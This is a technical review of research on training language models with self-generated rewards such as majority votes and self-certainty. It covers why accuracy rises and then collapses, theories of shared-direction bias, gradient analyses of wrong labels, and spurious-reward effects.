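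Written grades have worked less well for mathematics. Fang and colleagues tested them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.6% to 32.7% over three rounds. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74.2% to 71.6%. Using majority voting on the MATH training problems instead raised the two models to 49.8% and 75.4%, about the same as training with an answer key.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the graded answers were used in rounds of DPO and the votes in online reinforcement learning. But Fang and colleagues also compared both rewards directly with the correct ones, and votes were more accurate for both models. Written grades were much more accurate for the Qwen model than for the other model, so a more capable model may be a better judge of its own mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries a different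 remedy by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

The same reward can be used with different training methods. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, for example, studies majority votes using an online version of DPO.

### Models that write their own problems

Voting removes the need for known correct answers, but training still requires questions. Fang and colleagues start with only 500 problems from MATH and have the model write more. Each prompt includes some of the original problems and some that the model wrote recently, so that the new problems match the model's ability as it improves.

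A filter discards problems that are too long, too short, or too similar to earlier ones, and problems that mention a picture the model can't see. It also discards problems on which the model's answers agree too much or too little, because every advantage is zero when all the answers match, and the most common answer is probably unreliable when hardly any do. Without this agreement check, the reward kept rising while accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 11.6%.

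With the full filter, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on MATH-500 after three rounds of training on problems it wrote itself. It had reached 48.6% after the first round, compared with 49.7% after one round of training on 7,500 problems with correct answers.

In Fang and colleagues' method, the model gets no reward for writing a good problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, added one. They start with two copies of the same model, a writer and a solver, and train them in turn:

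1. The writer produces questions, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times.
2. The writer is rewarded for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree.
3. The trained writer produces 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions with a majority-vote reward while the writer's weights stay fixed.

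If $\hat p(x)$ is the share of the solver's answers that match its most frequent answer to question $x$, the writer's reward is

$$r_{\text{writer}}(x)=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-2\,\big|\hat p(x)-\tfrac12\big|-r_{\text{rep}}(x)\Big).$$

The repetition penalty $r_{\text{rep}}$ is the fraction of the batch that consists of similar questions. Without this penalty, a question earns 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. Questions on which about half the answers agree are useful for training because the solver's reward, which is either 0 or 1, varies most when both values are equally common, giving the solver both rewarded and unrewarded answers to learn from.

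Huang and colleagues call $\hat p$ the solver's accuracy, but it measures only agreement among the solver's answers. The writer would receive the full reward for the eight-answer question because four of the eight answers are 12. The question would also pass the filter and enter the training set with 12 as its label. The writer would receive the same reward for a question that the solver never answers correctly, provided that half of the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer. An ambiguous question could also earn the full reward if the solver interprets it one way half of the time.

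The solver's votes therefore determine two rewards, which shape the answers the solver learns to give and the questions the writer learns to ask. No outside check limits either reward, and a mistake in the vote can affect both.

The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The solver's votes matched those answers on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

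The solver still improved over these three rounds. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven mathematics tests, although the paper's main results table gives 49.9%. With questions from an untrained copy of the writer, the average reached only 45.0%, so rewarding the writer accounted for a large part of the gain. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the final average to 45.8%, and removing the filter lowered it to 47.4%. A fourth round also made the full system worse.

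Some systems that write their own tasks use an outside check. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a single model write and solve coding tasks, and checks the solutions by running the code. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it brought the same 4-billion-parameter model to 46.4%, so the more reliable check didn't give better results on these mathematics tests. *ANCORA* (2026) rewards the writer by $4p(1-p)$, which also peaks when $p$ is one half, but $p$ is the share of solutions that pass an actual check. If every solution fails, the writer earns nothing, even if all the failures look alike.

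Even an accurate measure of difficulty doesn't show whether a problem teaches anything useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises this objection for models that learn to use tools, because a question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) has several solvers answer each question and also rewards the writer when the solvers disagree. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the method to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge, guided by a fixed set of preference pairs, alongside the writer and solver.

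## Why accuracy rises and then collapses

When Shafayat et al. trained a model on its own votes over 17,398 problems, accuracy rose and then fell. He et al. found the same pattern with five self-predicted rewards. He et al. attribute the pattern to sharpening, in which training moves probability onto answers the model already preferred, improving accuracy on problems where the preferred answer is right and reducing it on the rest. Sharpening accounts for the rise, but not for runs in which nearly every reward ends up wrong. Whether a run ends that way depends partly on how many problems the model trains on, so training on one problem must affect the model's answers to others.

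### Sharpening on a single question

As in the earlier example with the answers 42 and 36, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. The effect of several rounds is easiest to follow in odds. If $p_k$ is the majority answer's share after $k$ rounds, its odds against all other answers change as follows:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

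Each fully optimised round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is correct. The table shows successive rounds for a question where a wrong answer initially leads the right one by five percentage points, with $\beta=1$.

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
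| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer keeps its 7-to-5 lead over the remaining answers throughout, because the vote treats every losing answer alike.

The rounds build on each other only because the KL penalty in the derivation is measured from the current policy each time. If it stayed anchored to the starting model, the wrong answer's share would stop rising at 0.64. Anchoring gives little protection at the much smaller penalties used in practice, because even one fully optimised round brings the share close to 1.

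Certainty rewards sharpen the policy more gradually. When the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_k\cdot\pi_k^{1/(\beta|y|)}$, where $\pi_k$ is the response's current probability and $|y|$ its number of tokens. For one-token answers and $\beta=1$, each round squares the shares and rescales them. Over two rounds, the wrong answer's share rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and then to 0.58, while the right answer's share rises from 0.35 to 0.36 and then falls to 0.34. This argument doesn't apply directly to self-certainty, because a less probable response can have a higher self-certainty score. He and colleagues still expect self-certainty to sharpen the policy, since it also favours concentrated probabilities.

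### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority's share approaches 1 and the remaining share shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update. In the main text, they assume that the winner of the vote never changes and that its share increases with every update.

An increase alone is not enough. A share that runs 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, halving its distance to 0.5 each time, increases forever without passing 0.5. The proof in their appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the fully optimised share. The majority's share then does approach 1. But if every update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the leftover share eventually shrinks per update by a factor of

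$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta}).$$

This equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if $\eta=1$, meaning every update reaches the optimum. With $\beta=1$ and updates that cover 1% of the distance, the factor is 0.994 instead of 0.37. Even with fully optimised rounds, the factor approaches 0.37 only near the end: in the table, the leftover share is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41.

The assumption that the same answer keeps winning requires many samples or a clear lead. Otherwise, a few lucky early votes could decide which answer takes over. He et al. tested the assumption on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per update. The winner never changed, and its share grew from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 updates. The assumption is less secure in their main experiments, which used eight rollouts.

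### The rise and the fall

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on three sets of competition problems and compared majority voting with an answer key.

Early in training, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards from the answer key, and sometimes better. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the competitions fell, and the vote matched the answer key less and less often on which responses to reward. The model's answers also became uniform faster than in training with the answer key.

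The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size per update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting, and the choice of settings mainly changed how soon. When they combined the settings that had kept training stable longest, it still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, after about four passes through the problems.

To show how training affects individual questions, 25 copies of the model were each trained on a different problem, with the average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, 22 copies had only become more likely to give the answer that was already their most likely one, right or wrong. Two switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and one switched from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

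If sharpening is all that happens, accuracy can rise without the most common answer to any question changing. For example, in a set of 100 questions, the right answer might be the most common on 60, with a 50% share, and have a 20% share on the other 40, where a wrong answer is the most common. A single sampled answer is then correct 38% of the time. Complete sharpening raises accuracy to 100% on the first group and lowers it to zero on the second, which gives 60% overall. This helps anyone who takes one answer from the model, although a vote among the starting model's answers would have given the same 60%.

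Accuracy can also fall below its starting point in this way, if wrong majorities are common and the right answers behind them still had sizeable shares. But this process can't push accuracy below the share of training questions that the initial majority vote got right. Some of He and colleagues' runs fell far below any plausible value for that share. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the proportion of correct rewards fell almost to zero within 200 updates, so the majority answer must have changed from right to wrong on some questions. Looking at questions one at a time also leaves out how errors combine within a batch, which is the subject of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

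In another test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions, counted the votes once, and made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. Agreement with the majority reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when the model's earlier mistakes don't affect new votes. But the settings were deliberately extreme, with a single example per update, and there was no matching run with correct answers as labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop the labels caused.

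### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

The five rewards failed in different ways, even after He and colleagues tuned the settings for each one separately. Accuracy declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and didn't collapse within one pass through the problems. Majority voting depends only on final answers, so it doesn't directly reward changes in the model's wording. He and colleagues think self-certainty pushes the model less strongly than rewarding probability directly.

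Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours brevity, and the model's answers became too short. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition because both average over tokens, and repeated text is easy to predict. For example, if a response has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 50 repeated tokens at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.26, but slightly lowers the probability of the whole response.

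Experiments on code cast doubt on He and colleagues' suggestion that averaging over tokens would probably cure the bias towards short answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four certainty rewards that average over tokens: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Within 100 updates, all four shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Repetition also increased. With rewards from real program tests, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

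The starting model may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to work through problems at length from 800,000 reasoning examples. During training, words that signal reconsideration or further reasoning became less than half as frequent. Long reasoning contains many points where several continuations are plausible, and removing those points raises the model's average certainty.

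### Programs that are confidently wrong

Jin and colleagues trained this model on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench. With rewards from program tests, it solved 15.4% of the benchmark's problems after 100 updates. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates and then declined. Accuracy fell furthest with self-certainty as the reward, to 9.3% after 200 updates.

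Confidence also became less informative. After 105 updates, self-certainty training had raised the confidence scores of both correct and incorrect programs. The scores distinguished the two better after training with program tests. Training on a certainty reward thus weakens the link between confidence and correctness that the reward depends on.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether training could begin with certainty rewards and switch to program tests later. Switching the self-certainty model to tests at update 50 and training for 40 more updates brought its accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as using tests from the beginning. Switching at update 105 brought it to only 12.0%, because by then its rollouts were so alike that the algorithm had little difference between them to reward. Jin and colleagues conclude that late checkpoints are hard to repair, but their results with other rewards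 support this only weakly. With token entropy, for example, the late switch reached 14.8% and the early one 15.1%. Starting with certainty rewards never clearly beat training with tests alone.

The study leaves out majority voting because two correct programs can have entirely different code. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing outputs instead. It runs each program on a set of generated inputs and rewards it for the fraction of inputs on which its output matches the most common one. Programs that share a bug can still make a wrong output the most common one.

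### Which starting models last longer

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with 1,024 training problems in each run. Majority voting helped only the Qwen2.5-Math models, which were pretrained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. Training with self-certainty as the reward ended in collapse in every setting.

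In one of these runs, Qwen2.5-3B at first improved at science with majority voting, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, it correctly worked out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its rollouts answered 0, so both responses matched the majority and earned the full reward. The model could evidently still solve these problems, but it had learned to give the same final answer each time.

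These findings are less favorable than He and colleagues' result that self-certainty was among the slowest to fail. Rahman and colleagues used largely the same training settings for all rewards rather than tuning them for each one. Earlier reports of gains don't necessarily conflict with these findings. Fang and colleagues, for instance, improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by about two points with majority voting, but a short run can end before the decline begins.

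He and colleagues also found large differences between models trained on the same 17,000 problems with majority voting. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates, while a version fine-tuned on example answers improved before it collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had not collapsed when its run ended, although He and colleagues call eventual collapse inevitable. More than 80% of its rewards stayed correct. But a strong starting model doesn't protect against every reward, since Jin and colleagues ruined the same model within 100 updates by rewarding it for certainty on code.

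Rahman and colleagues looked for the cause in how the models learn. With correct labels and only eight training problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Over those updates, the Llama model gained 10.8 points on the MATH-500 test and the Qwen model gained 29.7. The Llama model's written reasoning also supported its final answers less often than the Qwen model's did, as judged by another language model. It seems that the Llama model memorised answers while the Qwen model learned methods.

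Llama-3.2-3B improved during reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards when it was first fine-tuned on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning, but not when it was fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions. The best version had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning.

### Few problems are safer than many

He and colleagues next varied the size of the training set. They drew random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 updates, with 32 problems per update. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

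All runs had the same number of updates, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. Repeating questions therefore does not cause the collapse. On the smallest set, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1, which means the model settled on an answer to every problem without general damage.

Training on a test's own questions, as Zuo and colleagues did, usually means training on a small set. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of one competition, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on another competition. When they used 17,000 problems with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

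One suggested explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057. With 512 problems it was about twice as large, so the larger set moved the model further, but this doesn't explain why the movement was harmful.

With other rewards, training on a small set may not prevent accuracy from falling. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of their coding benchmark, performance under the certainty rewards declined more slowly than with the full training set, and responses became much shorter only after about 70 updates. Self-certainty training still eventually lowered accuracy from 16% to 10%, while accuracy under token-entropy training stayed at about 14%.

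### A direction that all problems share

Adding questions can turn a stable run into a collapse, which would not happen if every question sharpened separately. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the questions interact through the weights they share. An update on one question can also make the model slightly more likely to use a certain format or give a certain number, such as 0, on every question.

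In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy chooses plus with probability $p$, and three rollouts vote. A plus rollout loses the vote only if both of the others are minus, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a minus rollout the chance is $1-p^2$. The difference between them is $2p-1$, and the average push towards plus is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the gradient and is small when the model is nearly certain. The push is zero at $p=0.5$, positive above that and negative below. It peaks at $F^{*}=0.096$ when $p$ is about 0.79, then fades as $p$ approaches 1.

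Ding measures the preference for plus by $z=\ln[p/(1-p)]$ and gives each of the $N$ problems two components:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The number $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ says how strongly the common part affects each answer. On average, training with step size $\eta$ changes the preference at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

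where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is local sharpening. It gets weaker as $N$ grows, because the updates have to cover more problems. The second term doesn't get weaker, because every problem contributes to the shared component.

When half of the problems lean towards plus and the other half lean equally strongly towards minus, the average push is zero. But sampling noise will move $v$ a little. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time on each problem, which corresponds to $z=0.5$ or $z=-0.5$. A shared shift of 0.1 towards plus moves these values to 0.6 and −0.4. The push is then 0.067 towards plus on the first group and 0.047 towards minus on the second, so the shift grows. If the model is instead 88% sure, with $z=2$ or $z=-2$, the same shift leaves a push of 0.076 towards plus and 0.084 towards minus, so the shift shrinks.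 The change from growing to shrinking happens at 79%, where the push is strongest.

Local sharpening settles the answers in a time proportional to $N$, while the shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With more problems, the bias therefore has longer to grow before the answers are settled. If it becomes large enough, it reverses the answers that disagree with it, and every problem ends up with the same answer. This would explain why He and colleagues' largest sets collapsed although the model saw each problem only about once.

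From simulations, Ding estimates that collapse becomes likely at a critical number of problems

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^{*}/F(a)]},$$

where $a$ is the size of the initial preferences. With $a=0.5$, the formula gives about 127 problems for $\lambda=0.2$ and 506 for $\lambda=0.1$. More confident starting models tolerate larger sets. With $a=1$, or 73% confidence, and $\lambda=0.2$, the number is about 1,130. Direct simulations came close, with a critical number of 536 where the formula gives 506. Starting from preferences of 1.4 or more, which means at least 80% confidence, not one simulated problem changed its answer, even when training lasted ten times as long. Batch size mattered little: making it 16 times larger only about doubled the critical number.

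The values 127 and 506 are close to the 128 and 512 in He and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't confirm the theory, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model and other choices of $\lambda$ would give any other critical number. The critical number also depends on the training algorithm. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update, the simulated value at $\lambda=0.2$ was 899, about nine times as high as with plain gradient descent. The dependence on size is better evidence for the theory than the numerical match, but other explanations could produce it.

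### A test in a small network

Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the model briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes alone.

In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 82% to 50% because the network gave the same answer to every input. Larger training sets made collapse more common. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

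The strongest evidence comes from a version of the network that Ding built so that its preference always reverses when the two halves of the input swap places, as the correct answer does. This cancels any bias towards one answer and so removes the shared direction. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. In this network, at least, the shared direction causes the collapse.

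The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would fail. For each combination of network and training-set size, Ding used measurements of the network before it was trained on votes to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. They did rank the combinations well by risk of collapse. In one condition where the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared bias, 17 of 42 runs still collapsed.

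One reason is that the links between problems change in strength during training, while the predictions treat them as fixed. Some links also protect against collapse. If sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, the problems settle sooner, and in the simplified model a strong enough link of this kind prevents collapse at any size. In some of the networks, this protection weakened quickly once training began. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, which has many shared directions and far more than two possible answers.

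### Rewarding a balance of answers

The theory suggests a remedy: reward the model for giving different answers to different problems. Ding adds a bonus proportional to

$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of plus over the batch. The bonus is largest when plus and minus are equally common overall. It still allows the model to be certain about each problem, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus would keep every single answer uncertain.

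According to the theory, a weight above 0.5 always suppresses the shared bias. In simulations with up to 8,192 problems, no run with a weight of 0.5 or more collapsed, and accuracy stayed at the level that sharpening alone would give.

In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more did. But accuracy was still no better than chance. The networks had become confident and used both answers about equally often, but they divided the inputs by a rule unrelated to the sums. Because the bonus blocked the strongest shared direction, training had followed another one that kept the answers balanced. A developer would have had to compare the outputs with correct answers to detect this failure, since the answers remained varied. The bonus would also be unsuitable for a task on which one answer is more common.

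## Why training on wrong self-made labels can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson et al.) found that a model trained on its own majority votes got better at problems where its vote had been wrong. This is surprising because the majority vote is the model's most common answer, so training on a wrong vote should make that mistake more common.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was tested on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which appear in the training data. Before training, the model's most frequent answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of training on its majority-vote answers to other problems, its most frequent answer was correct on 13 of the 66, or 20%. Chance differences between samples would correct only about 7% of them. Of the 68 problems where the most frequent answer was correct before training, it became wrong on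 three.

In an earlier, more extreme case, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own votes for 32 problems, chosen because one wrong answer made up more than 40% of its responses to each. After 100 updates, none of the votes matched the correct answers, but the model's accuracy on two competitions had still improved. They also trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

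### A problem moves with its batch

In each training step, the program computes a gradient for every problem in the batch and applies the sum to the shared weights. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step, with 16 responses to each. They found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

The share is so small partly because a gradient step on one problem also has a large effect on others. In a test with eight problems, a small step along one problem's gradient changed the output on another problem more than half as much as a step along the second problem's own gradient did.

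A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's performance on that problem. In the first batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems. By a linear estimate, the update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch moved the weights in a helpful direction almost exactly as well as it would have with correct labels.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

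The vote and an answer key give the same rewards wherever the majority answer is right, so their updates differ only because of problems with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the ground-truth update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-b)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp.$$

The number $b$ is the share of the ground-truth update that is missing from the voting update. It changes the length of the step, much as a different learning rate would, and only $E_\perp$ changes the direction. If $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$, the angle between the two updates is $\arctan\frac{R}{1-b}$. In the first batch, $R$ was 0.43 and $b$ was −0.055, which gives an angle of 22 degrees. At step 20 the angle was 14 degrees.

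The size of $E_\perp$ depends on how the errors from different problems add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions add up to an arrow of length about 10. If they all point the same way, the total is 100. For $B$ vectors with typical length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$, the length of the sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|=s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)},$$

where $\rho$ is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Even a small $\rho$ matters in a large batch, because the shared part dominates once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$.

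Suppose 30% of the problems have a wrong majority, and each error is as long as a typical ground-truth gradient. Ground-truth gradients have an alignment of about 0.02 in Wilson and colleagues' measurements. The formula then gives these values of $R$:

| Problems in the batch | $R$ if the errors are unrelated | $R$ if the errors are as aligned as the ground-truth gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
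| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors fade as the batch grows, however common they are. Aligned errors never fall below 0.30.

The measured errors were almost unrelated, with an average alignment of 0.0004 or less at the start of training, about the same as for random rewards. This is plausible in mathematics, where a dropped minus sign in one problem has little in common with a misread diagram in another. A preference for short answers, by contrast, would push the model the same way on every problem.

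### The same error rate with opposite results

Comparing two updates directly understates how well they agree, because each depends on which problems happen to be in the batch. Even two ground-truth updates from different halves of a set of problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues correct for this noise with the ratio

$$a=\frac{\cos(\text{vote},\text{truth})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{truth},\text{truth})\;\cos(\text{vote},\text{vote})}},$$

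where each cosine compares an update from one half with an update from the other. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $a$ is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}=0.997$. Across five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. The true agreement can't exceed 1, but a noisy estimate of it can.

The researchers then deliberately corrupted the ground-truth rewards. Flipping each reward with a probability of 20% gives a correct response 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 60% as long but points in the same direction. They compared random flipping with flipping the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours brevity on every problem. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

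| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with the ground-truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Ground truth, flipped by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Ground truth, flipped by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Ground truth, flipped by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 8% | 1.00 |
| Match with one randomly chosen response | 19% | 0.96 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | n/a | 0.97 |
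| Response length | n/a | −0.42 |

At the same 20% error rate, random flips left the direction intact, but the length rule nearly destroyed it. Self-certainty came close to the ground-truth direction on the Qwen models, but its agreement fell to 0.76–0.79 on the two Llama models.

The measurements also help explain how He and colleagues' model could learn from labels that were nearly all wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' data, gradients from the majority-vote reward share a direction even on problems where the majority is wrong. Their average alignment is 0.009, compared with 0.007 for the ground-truth reward on the same problems. The difference between the two rewards has almost no shared direction, so the model must learn much the same general lesson from wrong votes as from correct labels.

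Part of that lesson may be to write the final answer in a readable form. In the first training step, a third of the responses had no readable final answer, and such responses get a reward of 0 whether the label comes from the vote or the answer key. In the run with ground-truth rewards, the readable share rose from 67% to 84% by step 8. Better formatting is unlikely to explain all 13 repaired majorities, because the vote already excludes unreadable answers.

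### What correct labels still add

Training on votes and training on ground truth did not produce equally good models, even though their updates agreed at each step. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% in the run trained on votes and to 84.5% in the run trained on ground truth. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with ground truth. Training on votes therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

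Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't clearly narrow the gap. The theory predicts this, because 256 problems are already enough for most unrelated errors to cancel. Some other, still unknown cause must be limiting the vote-trained model. The comparison used only one model and two runs with each reward.

The labels also have to be updated as the model changes. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the model's responses with the majority answers of the frozen starting model. These labels were correct on 33% of the problems, compared with 35% for the current model's majority answers. But the old labels supplied only 63% of the ground-truth part of the update, while the current labels supplied 98%. By then, training had concentrated the model's responses on fewer answers, so where the starting model's majority answer had become rare, few or no responses earned a reward.

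### Knowledge that is hard to reach

Shared weights explain how a lesson can spread from one problem to another, but the model still needs something to learn from. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training creates no information but makes "hidden knowledge" easier to reach. A model can easily compute the probability of any given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely hard.

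For example, suppose a model begins its response with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A, it continues in one of two ways equally often, so each complete response has a probability of 30%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that response has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with A, although the most likely complete response starts with B.

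Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. This often beat choosing token by token, and fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved the benefit in the cases they tried. How much sampling a model needs depends on its coverage,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is its most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $C$ is 100. They prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$.

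In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can gain from checking its own work. They had models answer each question 128 times and grade every answer, then discarded those with low grades. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, and 25 of the 50 kept are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points.

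The smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any grading method. Relative to the room for improvement, the gap grew with the computation spent on pretraining. On trivia questions it stayed below one point even for a model with 72 billion parameters, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it. Only the largest models benefited on small Sudoku puzzles, even though these are easy to check. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its answers by its own grades added 17 points. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size at which self-checking begins to work may have changed.

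When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds. Some of the improvement in the first round came from the models following the required answer format.

Voting has a similar gap between the accuracy of the vote and that of a single answer. On Wilson and colleagues' 134 hard problems, the vote was initially right 50% of the time and single answers 19%, a gap of 32 points. Training raised these figures to 59% and 37% and narrowed the gap to 21 points (both gaps are calculated before rounding). Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy came from catching up with the vote, as sharpening predicts, but the vote also improved.

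### Gains from a coin toss

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in many of the best-known results on voting. Its MATH-500 score started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with correct labels, 27.1 with labels set once by a vote among the starting model's answers, 24.1 with labels known to be wrong, and 21.4 with rewards assigned by coin toss. A large gain on this model is therefore weak evidence that the votes were informative.

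Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. The model often writes Python code while it reasons, and its answers are more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to at least 90%. Making the model begin every response by announcing a Python solution raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

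Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, correct labels also had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

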